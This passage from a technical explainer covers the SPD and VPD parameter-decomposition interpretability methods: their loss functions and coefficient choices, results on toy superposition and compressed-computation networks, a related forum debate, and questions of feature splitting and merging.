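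### The reconstruction losses

The comparison in step 6 is the stochastic reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\Big(f\big(x\mid W'(r^{(s)})\big),\,f(x\mid W)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the number of random draws per input, $W'(r^{(s)})$ stands for the masked matrices from draw $s$, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The researchers at first used an early version of this loss only to check decompositions. Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's authors, suggested training on it.

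Step 7 gives the layerwise version, in which $L$ is the number of matrices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}=\frac{1}{LS}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\Big(f\big(x\mid W^1,\dots,W'^{\,l}(r^{l,(s)}),\dots,W^L\big),\,f(x\mid W)\Big)$$

This loss masks only matrix $l$ but still compares the network's final outputs. If the subcomponents add up to the weights, masking one matrix is the same as masking all of them with every $r$ in the other matrices equal to 1. In theory, a decomposition that passed every possible test with all the matrices masked would therefore pass this one too.

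The layerwise loss helps in practice. The SPD paper says that masking everything at once makes the loss noisy, because every subcomponent with an importance below 1 changes the output at the same time. In their later work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues write that the two losses did better together than either did alone because they cover a wider variety of ablations. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the other matrices contain 20 subcomponents with an importance of 0, the chance that a random draw leaves all of them at least 90% intact is one in $10^{20}$, so the first loss will practically never test one matrix while the rest of the network works normally.

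The layerwise loss can't replace the first one either, because it masks only one matrix at a time. If two subcomponents in different matrices can each supply the whole answer, masking one leaves the other intact, so they could both have an importance of 0.

Without the two reconstruction losses, nothing would stop all the importances from falling to 0. The subcomponents would only have to add up to the weights, which they can do in infinitely many ways.

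### The minimality loss and the total

Step 4 adds up the importances, after raising each to a power $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big|g_c^l(x)\big|^p$$

Without this loss, the predictors could set every importance to 1, and any split that adds up correctly would have a perfect score.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}$$

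For the five-feature model, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were 1, $\beta_3$ was 0.003 and $p$ was 1. Without the faithfulness loss, the subcomponents could form a different network with the same outputs.

A simplified case shows how $\beta_3$ works against the reconstruction losses. Suppose there is one output, and completely removing a subcomponent would change it by $c$. With a mask of $m$, the error is $c(1-m)$. Averaging its square over all the random draws gives $c^2(1-g)^2/3$, so leaving out the layerwise loss, training has to minimize

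$$\tfrac{1}{3}c^2(1-g)^2+\beta_3\,g$$

The lowest point is at $g=1-3\beta_3/(2c^2)$, or at $g=0$ if this is negative. With $\beta_3=0.003$ and $c=1$, the importance is 0.9955, close enough to 1. With $\beta_3=0.1$, it drops to 0.85. The researchers found this symptom of too high a coefficient in their 100-feature model. The formula also gives the tolerance that the definition of causal importance leaves unspecified. At $\beta_3=0.003$, a subcomponent has importance 0 if removing it changes the output by less than about 0.067.

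### Why five pieces cost less than two

Singular value decomposition would split the first matrix of the five-feature model into two pieces, whereas SPD finds five, one for each column, because of the minimality loss.

If each subcomponent holds one column, an input needs one subcomponent for every feature that is on. Each of the five features is on with probability 0.05, so an input needs 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 subcomponents on average.

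With the two pieces from singular value decomposition, an input with no active features needs neither piece. Almost any active feature needs both, because its direction is a mixture of the two directions that the pieces write. The chance that at least one feature is active is $1-0.95^5$, or about 0.226, so an input needs 2 × 0.226 = 0.45 pieces on average. If one piece wrote exactly along one feature's direction, that feature would need only that piece when it was active alone, and the average would fall to 0.41. The pieces can't line up with two features at once, because the pieces' directions are perpendicular and no two directions in the pentagon are.

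Both splits add up to the right matrix, and both reproduce the output if the predictor gives the right importances. Only the minimality loss differs between them. After multiplication by $\beta_3$, the difference is only about 0.0006, but no other loss offsets it, so the coefficient can be small. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes the right value as just large enough to separate out the subcomponents without distorting them.

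The result depends on how rarely the features are on. If each is on with probability $q$, the expected minimality loss is $5q$ with five pieces and $2(1-(1-q)^5)$ with two. These are equal when $q$ is about 0.36. Above that, inputs usually have several active features, and using the same two pieces every time gives a lower loss. So with much denser data, the minimality loss would favor a different decomposition of the same network.

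The second matrix is a little messier because the ReLU lets a little interference between features through on some inputs, and the network needs extra subcomponents to reproduce it. The explainer notes that this doesn't change the outcome as long as such inputs are rare enough to keep the average penalty below that of two pieces.

Because the minimality loss adds up importances input by input, it does not favor separating two mechanisms that are never active together if one rank-one subcomponent can hold both. Each input needs at most one subcomponent whether the mechanisms share it or have one each. VPD therefore adds a second penalty, the frequency minimality loss, which grows slightly faster than the number of positions where a subcomponent is important. If $s$ is that number and the importances are all 0 or 1, the penalty is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. One subcomponent that is important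 at 100 positions has a penalty of 666 units, while two that are important at 50 positions each have a total penalty of 567, so giving each mechanism its own subcomponent lowers the penalty.

### Why a power above 1 still works

SPD used $p=2$ for all but the smallest toy models. In a sparse autoencoder, a power above 1 would work against sparsity. The penalty there applies to how strongly each latent is on, so spreading the same information over many latents lowers it. One latent with a value of 1 adds $1^2=1$ to the penalty, but two copies with values of 0.5 add only $0.25+0.25=0.5$.

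Splitting a subcomponent doesn't lower the penalty in SPD, because importance measures what fraction of a subcomponent the network needs, not how much the subcomponent contributes. If training splits a needed subcomponent into two halves, the network needs all of each half. Both halves then have an importance of about 1, and the penalty rises from 1 to 2. Bushnaq and colleagues offer this explanation for why importances stayed sparse with $p=2$. It doesn't cover redundant parts that can replace each other, where a power above 1 does favor sharing the importance.

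The power still affects how training treats small importances:

| Importance | Cost with $p=2$ | Cost with $p=1$ | Cost with $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $p=2$, small importances add almost nothing to the penalty, so there is little pressure to bring them all the way down to 0. In the simplified case above, a subcomponent that changes the output by 0.067 has an importance of 0 when $p$ is 1 but a third when $p$ is 2. With $p=0.4$, the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents with any importance, which is what minimality is meant to measure. But low powers are harder to train with. The penalty is then steepest near 0, so if the predictor has wrongly switched off a subcomponent, raising its importance increases the penalty sharply before the subcomponent becomes useful again.

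VPD gets some of both advantages by lowering the power during training ("annealing"). The power falls linearly from 2.0 to 0.4 over 400,000 steps, passing 1 at step 250,000. The number of important subcomponents per position therefore starts high and keeps falling. Bushnaq and colleagues advise looking at the minimality loss rather than this number early in a run, because the loss better predicts the final number.

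### One random draw is enough

SPD tests only one mask combination per input at each training step, though the number of possible combinations is enormous. Bushnaq and colleagues found this single draw ($S=1$) sufficient for the toy models, and with VPD, more draws produced similar training behaviour.

One random draw of masks per input is probably enough for the same reason that ordinary neural networks can learn from small batches of data. A single draw gives a noisy but unbiased gradient, and the noise averages out over many inputs and steps. Each of the 4,096 inputs in a batch gets its own draw, so over 40,000 steps the five-feature model trains on about 164 million combinations of an input and a set of masks. A second draw per input would nearly double the computation in each step to reduce noise that later steps average out anyway.

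This argument applies to the average error over all permitted masks. A rare combination of mask values that causes a large error hardly affects the average, and random draws may never include it. VPD's adversarial loss addresses that problem.

### The cost of masking one matrix at a time

With $L$ matrices and $S$ draws, a training step takes one run of the target model, $S$ runs with every matrix masked, and $L\times S$ runs with a single matrix masked. When $S=1$, the total is $L+2$. The deepest toy model in the SPD paper has six matrices, so each step takes eight runs. The same procedure would take 26 runs for the four-layer language model that VPD decomposed, which has 24 matrices, and 242 for a 40-layer model with six matrices per layer. Every run except the target model's also requires a backward pass. A deeper model needs more single-matrix runs and each run takes longer, so the compute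 for the layerwise loss grows roughly with the square of the depth.

VPD replaces both losses with a single one that masks a random subset of the matrices. For every position in every text, it picks a whole number $k$ from 1 to $L$ and masks $k$ randomly chosen matrices, while the others keep their original weights. With 24 matrices, the chance of masking just one is 1 in 24, as is the chance of masking all of them, and the average number masked is 12.5. The loss therefore covers both of the old tests and the cases in between, using only one masked run. This reduces the 26 runs to two, not counting those for the adversarial loss.

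Christensen and Smith introduced a similar loss some months earlier, but their aim was to stop training from building new circuits in the spare subcomponents of GPT-2 small. Such a circuit works only if its parts in different layers are all present. Each run masks a random subset of layers and uses the original weights in the rest, so a new circuit can't rely on all its parts being present.

### Should the comparison come earlier?

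Subsets reduce the compute needed for each step, but the loss still compares only final outputs, so the learning signal for a first-layer matrix must pass back through every later layer. Cao and colleagues argue that this is a weakness in deep models. Their own method compares outputs at the matrix being decomposed, so the signal doesn't pass through any other layer. When they added this comparison to VPD, its components became easier to interpret and overlapped less, though VPD still did worse than their method. They also tried adding VPD's ablation losses to their own method, but the effects were mixed or negative, so they left those losses out.

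Bushnaq and colleagues don't require each matrix's output to match the original network's because, in a network with superposition, part of every activation vector is interference that doesn't affect the final answer. A decomposition that reproduced the vector perfectly would have to include the causes of that interference. VPD matches the internal activations fairly well even without training on them. Its mean squared error was 0.41, compared with 0.33 in a version trained to reduce this error.

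SPD and Cao and colleagues' method have partly different goals. Components that pass Cao and colleagues' tests are readable, but the method doesn't train them to add up to the weights or to survive arbitrary ablations. Those two requirements make SPD's subcomponents candidates for the network's own mechanisms. Cao and colleagues' results still suggest that a signal from the final output alone may be too weak in deep networks. The VPD language model has only four layers, so it is a weak test of that concern.

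### Choosing the coefficients

The coefficients in a finished run can look strange because the losses have such different scales. These are the values from the last step of VPD's training on the language model:

| Loss | Value | Coefficient | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (size of the delta components) | 0.0000024 | 10,000,000 | 24.0 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
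| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Minimality, including frequency | 1,102 | 0.0002 | 0.22 |

Faithfulness makes up 97% of the total, so the total is almost useless for judging the decomposition. The important balance is among the last three rows, which are similar in size.

For a new model, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest leaving both reconstruction coefficients at 0.5 and setting the others relative to them. Results aren't very sensitive to the faithfulness coefficient, so they suggest raising it by factors of ten until the sum of the subcomponents performs almost exactly like the target model. The frequency coefficient can start at half the minimality coefficient. Most of the tuning goes into the minimality coefficient and the learning rates. Goodfire acknowledged in 2025 that SPD still had "non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings, and the VPD recipe suggests that this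 sensitivity remains.

The researchers recommend starting with more subcomponents than necessary. At the end of a trial run, a plot of the subcomponents' average importances on a logarithmic scale usually shows a sharp drop between those the network uses and those it doesn't. Counting the ones above the drop gives a better number for the next run. The researchers say training works best with up to about twice as many as necessary, but their own language model run started with about four times as many as were alive at the end and still gave usable results.

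Harder than any of this is deciding whether the result is right when nobody knows the answer. The SPD paper proposes several checks:

- **Performance:** The gap between the masked network and the target model should be negligible. For a language model, one can translate it into training compute. With random masks, VPD's language model has a prediction loss of 2.84, which the target model had reached after only 27% of its training. By this standard the gap is far from negligible.
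- **Interference:** The reconstruction losses needn't reach zero, but they shouldn't be larger than the noise from unused mechanisms in superposition could plausibly explain.
- **Known mechanisms:** The matrix that turns tokens into vectors should split into one mechanism per token, because each token uses only its own column. Researchers can reject settings that fail to find this. VPD left that matrix out of its decomposition, so the check wasn't available there.

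If a model has no known mechanisms to test SPD against, researchers can insert the copying layer mentioned earlier, an identity matrix. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, and SPD should treat the layer as a single mechanism that the model uses on nearly every input. In a layer with 768 dimensions, it should find 768 subcomponents that are almost always important together. If it finds thousands that are each important on a few inputs, it is splitting one mechanism into many, and the settings need to change. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because copying is about the simplest thing a matrix can do. Settings that recover an identity matrix could still be wrong for mechanisms that are rarely active or that share their directions with others.

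## What the method recovers in toy models with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they could largely work out in advance. They reused three kinds of network from the APD work. One stores features in superposition, one computes more functions than it has neurons, and one spreads such functions over two layers. They added harder variants, including a three-layer network and a superposition model with an extra identity matrix in the middle. On the superposition models, SPD's decomposition almost exactly matches the expected one. The other results are harder to judge because the researchers weren't sure beforehand about part of the correct answer.

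### Features in superposition

The superposition model, which earlier sections used as an example, computes

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

Here $W$ squeezes the features into fewer dimensions, its transpose $W^\top$ expands them again, and $b$ is a bias. The small version stores five features in two dimensions, and the larger stores 40 in ten. Each feature is on 5% of the time.

The expected answer, as explained earlier, is one rank-one piece per column of $W$. Two scores measure how close a decomposition comes to it. For each column $W_j$ of the target matrix, one looks at column $j$ of every piece and picks the piece where that column points most nearly the same way as $W_j$. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average agreement in direction over all $m$ columns:

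$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_c\frac{P_{c,j}\cdot W_j}{\|P_{c,j}\|\,\|W_j\|}$$

Here $P_{c,j}$ is column $j$ of piece $c$. The cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean L2 ratio (ML2R) compares lengths, using the best-matching piece $c(j)$ for each column:

$$\mathrm{ML2R}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\|P_{c(j),j}\|}{\|W_j\|}$$

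Suppose a target column is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. A learned column of (0.72, 0.54) has a cosine similarity of 1 but a length ratio of 0.9. A learned column of (0.8, 0.5) points about 5 degrees off, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.996 and a length ratio of 0.94.

| Model | Method | MMCS | ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
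| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD's columns already pointed in nearly the right directions, but they were 7% to 11% too short on average. SPD's columns are within about 1% of the correct length.

A single piece equal to the whole of $W$ would get a perfect 1 on both scores, although it explains nothing. SPD can't produce that result, because all the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along one line, and no two columns in the pentagon do. Five perfect matches therefore require five different pieces. The scores also don't measure leftover pieces or stray entries in other columns, but the plots from the five-feature run show neither. SPD started with 20 subcomponents, and only five ended up noticeably large, each containing one column. Goodfire's *SPD paper report*, a log of the training runs, lists a run on the larger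 model that started with 200 subcomponents, five times as many as it needed.

SPD also found these answers more reliably than APD: its results held across random starting points and took less tuning. APD was very brittle on the five-feature model, and Braun and colleagues got it to work only by calculating the attributions from the components they were training instead of from the target model. This change didn't help with their other networks. They suspected that the brittleness came from heavy interference between five features in only two dimensions. SPD succeeded despite the same interference, which is a meaningful advance even though the network is tiny.

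### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

The second kind of network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. It has 100 inputs and 50 neurons. Each input is zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For every input $x$, the network should output $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so 0.5 becomes 1 and −0.5 stays −0.5.

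A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to a vector of 1,000 numbers, using a random unit vector for each input. A residual connection carries this vector to the end unchanged. An input matrix also feeds it to the 50 ReLU neurons, and an output matrix turns their values back into 1,000 numbers. The network adds the two results and computes 100 outputs from the sum with the transpose of the random matrix. The residual connection supplies $x$, so the neurons only need to supply $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. APD and SPD decompose the input and output matrices, but not the random ones.

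*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues, 2025) puts the trained network's error at about 0.06. The obvious strategy, giving 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignoring the rest, would do worse. The average square of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 1/6 when an input is on, so ignoring half of the inputs gives an error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The network instead treats all 100 inputs about equally and underestimates each one. For an input of 1, it outputs about 1.6 instead of 2. It spreads each function over several neurons, which each contribute to several functions.

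To see which neurons work on which function, Braun and colleagues calculate a contribution for every pair of a neuron $n$ and an input $i$:

$$\text{contribution}_{n,i}=(W_{\text{in}}W_E)_{n,i}\times(W_UW_{\text{out}})_{i,n}$$

$W_E$ and $W_U$ are the random matrices at the start and the end. The first factor is how strongly the neuron responds to input $i$, and the second is how strongly it affects output $i$. If a neuron's value rises by 0.5 per unit of input, and the output rises by 0.4 per unit of the neuron's value, the neuron's contribution is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. When one input is positive and the rest are zero, the contributions of the neurons that switch on add up to the slope of the function they compute together. The ideal slope is 1, and the trained network's is about 0.6.

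Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the calculation with each subcomponent in place of the whole input matrix and took the largest result. For example, if SPD has isolated the computation for input 42, one subcomponent should use the same neurons as the full network does for that input, and just as strongly. The 5,000 contributions, one for each pair, closely match those of the target model. When the researchers turned on one input at a strength of 0.75, the predictors marked only the corresponding subcomponent of the input matrix as important.

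The important result for the input matrix is that each of the 100 pieces SPD found serves a different input. The count itself isn't evidence, because SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix for this network and couldn't have found more. Minimality strongly favors one piece per input. An average of one input is on at a time, so an example then needs one piece on average. Fifty pieces would be enough to build the matrix, but most active inputs would then need nearly all of them. At least one input is on in 63% of examples, so the average would be about 32 pieces per example.

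In the output matrix, SPD used only 50 of the 100 subcomponents. A single active input turned on many of them at once, so the researchers concluded that the 50 form a single block of rank 50, which is the whole matrix. APD had found 100 components that each held a part of the output matrix for one input.

### Why APD's output pieces were probably wrong

The strongest reason to prefer SPD's answer is algebraic. Suppose a smaller network has two neurons and three inputs, and turning on each input alone gives the neuron values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A separate output piece for the third input would have to respond to (1, 1) but not to (1, 0) or (0, 1). But a direction that gives zero for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must have zeros in both entries, so it gives zero for (1, 1) too. The third input's piece will therefore also produce output for at least one of the other two inputs.

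The second matrix of the superposition model has the same problem, but the ReLU that follows it removes most of the stray output. In compressed computation, no ReLU follows the output matrix, so the stray output remains in the model's output. Fifty neurons can't give 100 inputs separate readings, just as two neurons can't for three. If each input had its own piece of the output matrix, shrinking the pieces for inactive inputs would change the output, so those pieces would count as important too.

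APD could fail to detect this because its second pass completely removes every unselected component, along with its strays, and the remaining component can give roughly the right output alone. SPD leaves random fractions of the unneeded components in place, so their strays cause errors.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen $k$, the preset number of active components. This explanation is plausible, as discussed earlier. They also say that SPD reproduces the original computation more cleanly, but their evidence for this is more mixed.

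Some of APD's components, besides handling their own input, also carried part of the computation for a second one. Braun and colleagues discovered this by switching off half of the components at a time. The output barely changed in most runs that kept the components for the active inputs, and it changed a lot in runs that removed them. But the errors in both kinds of run fell into two clusters because of the components that served two inputs. SPD's predictors don't show this double use, which favors SPD overall but is little evidence about the output matrix in particular.

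SPD's neuron contributions are closer to the target model's and less shrunken than APD's, but the two are not calculated in quite the same way. For APD, both factors of a contribution come from one component, so any shrinkage in its input part compounds the shrinkage in its output part. If each were 10% too small, the contribution would be 19% too small. For SPD, only the input factor comes from a single subcomponent. The output factor uses the sum of all the output subcomponents, which should be close to the full output matrix. SPD would therefore look better even if its input pieces were no more accurate than APD's. The comparison also can't show whether the output matrix should be split, because the SPD calculation never splits it.

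The SPD paper says that its answer seems to fit a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time. The algebra above suggests that APD's answer is wrong without relying on that theory.

### Functions that span several layers

The third kind of network has the same task, but its neurons sit in two or three successive layers, each with its own input and output matrix. Each function now uses neurons in every layer, so this tests whether SPD's pieces still correspond to functions.

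| Layers | Neurons per layer | Functions | Starting subcomponents per matrix | Groups in the input matrices | Rank of the output block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 17 | 102 | 500 | 102 | 51 |

In each case, SPD gives every function its own subcomponent in each input matrix, and the subcomponents for one function become important together. The output subcomponents in all the layers are important together for every function, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as one component that spans the layers. The number of groups is better evidence here than in the one-layer network, because SPD had several times as many subcomponents as it needed and still found the expected number of groups.

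SPD didn't group pieces across layers. The researchers did that by checking which inputs made each piece important, which was easy because they could turn on one function at a time. The experiments show that SPD can produce pieces that fit together across layers, but not that an algorithm could find the groups without such help.

APD decomposed the two-layer network less cleanly than the one-layer version. More of its components handled two functions, and some functions needed several components. With more than two layers, APD was so sensitive to its settings that the researchers struggled to get a decomposition at all. The three-layer network is therefore the clearest example in this group of a network that SPD could decompose and APD couldn't.

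SPD also had some problems in the deeper networks. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions are slightly but systematically larger than the target model's. This is the opposite of APD's shrinkage, and it doesn't appear with one layer or three. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't understand it and suggest poor settings may be responsible. If the subcomponents still add up to the weights, other subcomponents must be cancelling the excess. Random masks should disrupt this cancellation, so the skew suggests that training hadn't fully separated the functions.

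Unlike the results for the superposition models, those for the deeper networks also depend on the random starting point. The researchers suspect that some starting values are unfavorable. They don't report how often a run succeeds, so it is hard to know how typical the published runs are. This would matter more for a network with no known answer, where nobody could tell a successful run from a failed one by looking at the pieces.

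The number of subcomponents counted as in use depends on the importance threshold. According to Goodfire, many subcomponents in the three-layer network have importances slightly above zero but little influence on the masked network. Counting these as in use would make the decomposition look much less sparse than it effectively is. Later versions of the code use a higher threshold for these counts, such as 0.1.

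### Does an unsplit matrix explain anything?

The block in the output matrix started an argument on LessWrong, the forum where the researchers announced SPD. One reader couldn't see how the method "does anything at all". The reader argued that SPD had split only the easy matrix in the one-layer network. This was the input matrix, which reads 100 inputs from a 1,000-dimensional space that has plenty of room to keep them apart. The reader was more interested in how the results for 100 functions share 50 neurons, but there SPD had returned the whole output matrix, which the reader thought revealed nothing about it.

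Bushnaq replied that SPD leaves a matrix whole if the network uses it as one global linear map, applying the same linear operation to every input. If the matrix is followed by a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, that treats different inputs differently, SPD will usually split the matrix. On this view, the undivided output matrix reflects how the network uses it, not a failure of the method.

Two toy models show that how SPD splits a matrix depends on what the network does with the matrix's result, as it should. In the superposition model, the second matrix maps five features from two dimensions to five. In the compressed computation model, the output matrix maps the results for 100 functions from 50 dimensions to 1,000. Both matrices receive more features than they have input dimensions, but SPD splits the first by feature, as *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* explains, and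 leaves the second whole. The important difference is that a ReLU follows the first matrix.

The reader then raised a more practical worry about transformers, where the residual connections give every MLP's output matrix a direct linear route to the model's final scores. If SPD doesn't split a matrix whenever the route after it is linear, it might not split any of these matrices, which hold a large share of a language model's weights. The reader expected a good method to split these matrices into parts that each write the result of one computation.

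Bushnaq thought this expectation was mistaken. In a network with a residual connection, it is often best to use the output matrix as one global linear map. A separate piece for each computation would respond to the results of all the others and add a lot of noise for little benefit. Bushnaq said he had made the same mistake in earlier theoretical work until Linda Linsefors pointed it out. If real networks use these matrices as global maps, he wanted SPD to show it.

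They also disagreed about interference. The reader believed real networks arrange their overlapping features so that the interference is useful, since the arrangement could reflect patterns in the world. Synthetic data with independent features would hide this. Bushnaq agreed the arrangement matters, but doubted that interference between whole circuits could be made helpful in general. If it were, he would take that as evidence that superposition is a poor description of what the model is doing. Neither offered measurements from a trained language model.

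Bushnaq has the better case on whether SPD gave the right answer for this toy network, but the reader had a fair point about how much that answer explains. If we know that a matrix acts as one block, we can avoid looking for 100 separate mechanisms in it, but we still don't know what the block does. This hardly matters in the toy network, because a person can describe the task in one line. In a large model, we would still need to explain a block with a rank of several hundred, and the way SPD split the block into pieces would be largely arbitrary.

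### Does the network compute in superposition?

The compressed-computation network was supposed to show that SPD can separate functions that share neurons. The same month the SPD paper appeared, Bhagat and colleagues reported that the network probably doesn't compute 100 functions with 50 neurons in the intended sense. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the APD paper, supervised their work.

The explanation lies in the random directions at the start of the network. They aren't exactly perpendicular, and two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. When the network reads off its outputs, each active input therefore leaks slightly into the other 99 outputs through the residual connection. To get the outputs right, the neurons have to cancel these leaks as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that one can describe the neurons' task as producing

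$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

where the mixing matrix $M$ contains the corrections for the leaks. A simpler network trained directly on this task behaved in the same way as the original.

The network's good score came from the leaks. Without $M$, the trained network did no better than the simple strategy of handling half of the inputs and ignoring the rest. As $M$ increased from zero, the error fell almost in a straight line, then rose again once $M$ became too large. To test whether the leaks only helped training find a good solution, the researchers trained a network with the leaks and then continued its training without them. The error immediately rose to the simple strategy's level or higher, so the advantage depends on the leaks themselves.

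The weights also suggest this. The directions that the neurons read and write lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by $M$. A network built from $M$ alone, with no training, beat the simple strategy but did worse than the trained network. The researchers haven't fully worked out how the trained network operates, which is why the title includes "probably".

Braun and colleagues already suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than true computation in superposition would, which is partly why they chose the name "compressed computation". On LessWrong, Bushnaq accepted the new finding and agreed that the network is "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped".

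The finding doesn't make SPD's decomposition wrong, because SPD splits whatever weights it receives, and the 100 input pieces still match how the network handles each input. But it does make the success weaker evidence of what SPD can do, and another argument from the LessWrong discussion suggests the result was easier still to get. The 100 input directions are linearly independent, so for each input there is some direction that responds to it and gives exactly zero for the other 99. The input matrix can therefore split perfectly into one piece per input, whatever the neurons go on to compute. Since inputs are rarely on, minimality favors that split. SPD still had to find it from random starting values, and a decomposition into neurons would have missed it. However, the test doesn't establish that SPD can untangle many computations that truly share a small set of neurons.

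A newer version of this network would be a better test. A comment under Bhagat and colleagues' post suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily, so that the network would no longer do best by ignoring half of the inputs. Researchers have since removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The new network handles all 100 inputs about equally well, with five to seven neurons for each, and the researchers have worked out most of how it operates. They built it partly to test methods like SPD.

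### What "known answer" means here

The SPD paper says that its toy models have known "ground-truth mechanisms", which is fair for the superposition models. Braun and colleagues had set out the one-piece-per-column answer in the APD paper, well before anyone ran SPD. But they found it by asking which pieces would be faithful, minimal and simple, and SPD's training pursues much the same goals. Agreement with this answer therefore shows that the training finds the decomposition the criteria favor, but not that the criteria pick out a network's real mechanisms. That requires a separate reason to believe the answer. The superposition model provides one, because a person can follow a single feature through the network and see that it uses only its own column.

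The output matrix in compressed computation is different, because Bushnaq and colleagues settled on a single block as the right answer only after SPD had found one. The match therefore doesn't count as a successful prediction. If SPD had returned 100 output pieces instead, the paper could have reported that as agreement with the earlier work.

The revised answer is probably right, and there are reasons for it besides its fit with SPD. The algebra about 50 neurons and 100 inputs is a good reason to expect a block, and anyone could have written it down before the experiment. Linsefors had also corrected the theory about output matrices before the LessWrong discussion, and the SPD paper credits those corrections with helping to interpret this network. But the evidence for the revised answer comes mostly from this reasoning, so the experiment supports SPD less than the superposition results do.

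The deeper networks don't settle the matter, because the paper's reasons for expecting their output matrices to form a single block are the same as for the one-layer network. If that reasoning were wrong for one layer, it would also be wrong for two and three. Finding such blocks does show that SPD behaves consistently as networks get deeper.

By 2026 the team was using the term "ground truth" more carefully. In their paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all their criteria "strong candidates" for a network's mechanisms, and they put the term in quotation marks in that passage. They still say that parameter decomposition can identify known mechanisms in toy models, including ones that operate on "representations in superposition". The five-feature and 40-feature models support that claim. The compressed-computation network was meant to test the broader claim that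 the methods can separate computations in superposition.

The APD paper also tests a network whose weights Braun and colleagues wrote by hand, so the correct decomposition doesn't depend on interpretation. The network approximates four curves, each with its own ten neurons, and a switch in the input turns each curve on or off. The correct decomposition has one part per curve, and the designers know which part every weight belongs to. APD got this roughly right in a run that the researchers describe as cherry-picked. Some components included weights that don't exist in the network, and others were missing weights that had ended up in other components. Small changes in the settings led to very different results, perhaps because the network was never trained. The SPD paper reports no result for this network. It would be a useful check because each part spans two layers and has a rank above one,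 so SPD would have to find pieces that combine into the known parts.

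## Whether the method splits or merges mechanisms wrongly

A decomposition can wrongly split one mechanism into many pieces or merge several mechanisms into one. Sparse dictionary methods are known for the first error, called feature splitting, and Braun and colleagues claimed in the APD paper that parameter decomposition avoids it. Later tests mostly support that claim. But SPD turned out to have nothing that prevents merging, and the remedy that VPD added in 2026 slightly encourages splitting.

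### Why bigger dictionaries split features

Suppose one layer of a network copies its input, a vector of two numbers, and a transcoder has to predict the layer's output with as few active latents as possible. If the transcoder has a hundred latents, it can spread their directions around a circle so that a single latent comes close to the right answer on every input. With a thousand, a single latent comes closer still, so the transcoder's score keeps improving as latents are added, even though the layer only copies its input. Bushnaq and colleagues used a linear layer like this to explain splitting in 2025, and said that similar arguments apply to nonlinear layers. Goodfire describes the result as a set of accounts at different resolutions that don't converge on the simplest explanation of how the model works.

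The SPD paper argues that SPD should do better because extra pieces would stop the subcomponents from adding up to the original weights. This reason is incomplete, because one more piece can always correct the sum. The requirement that rules out splitting is that the unimportant pieces can be present or absent in any combination.

### One made-up piece for every input

In their 2026 work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the useless decomposition mentioned earlier, which has one made-up component for every training input. Each of these components has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. A final component has an importance of 0 on every input and makes the components sum to the target model's weights.

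The smallest example is a network with one weight, 2, which doubles its input. For three training inputs, the made-up components are 2, 2 and 2, and a correcting component of −4 brings the sum back to 2. Each input needs only one component, and the output is exactly right with all the others off. By the criteria of faithfulness to the weights and minimality, this is an excellent decomposition. In a larger network, however, the same construction would be a lookup table of the training data. Someone could build it from the target model's outputs, using the model's weights only for the final correction, and it would be no help on a new input.

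Switching on unimportant components exposes the problem. The network multiplies its input by 4 instead of 2 if the first two components are both on, and by −2 if the first is on with the correcting component. To keep the output the same under every combination, all four components would have to count as important on every input. This would give them a much higher minimality loss than an undivided weight of 2.

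The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose the set of components $S_1$ explains how a model closes a bracket in one text, and $S_2$ explains how it picks a pronoun in another. If unimportant components really can be on or off, a network containing both sets should still handle both texts:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)$$

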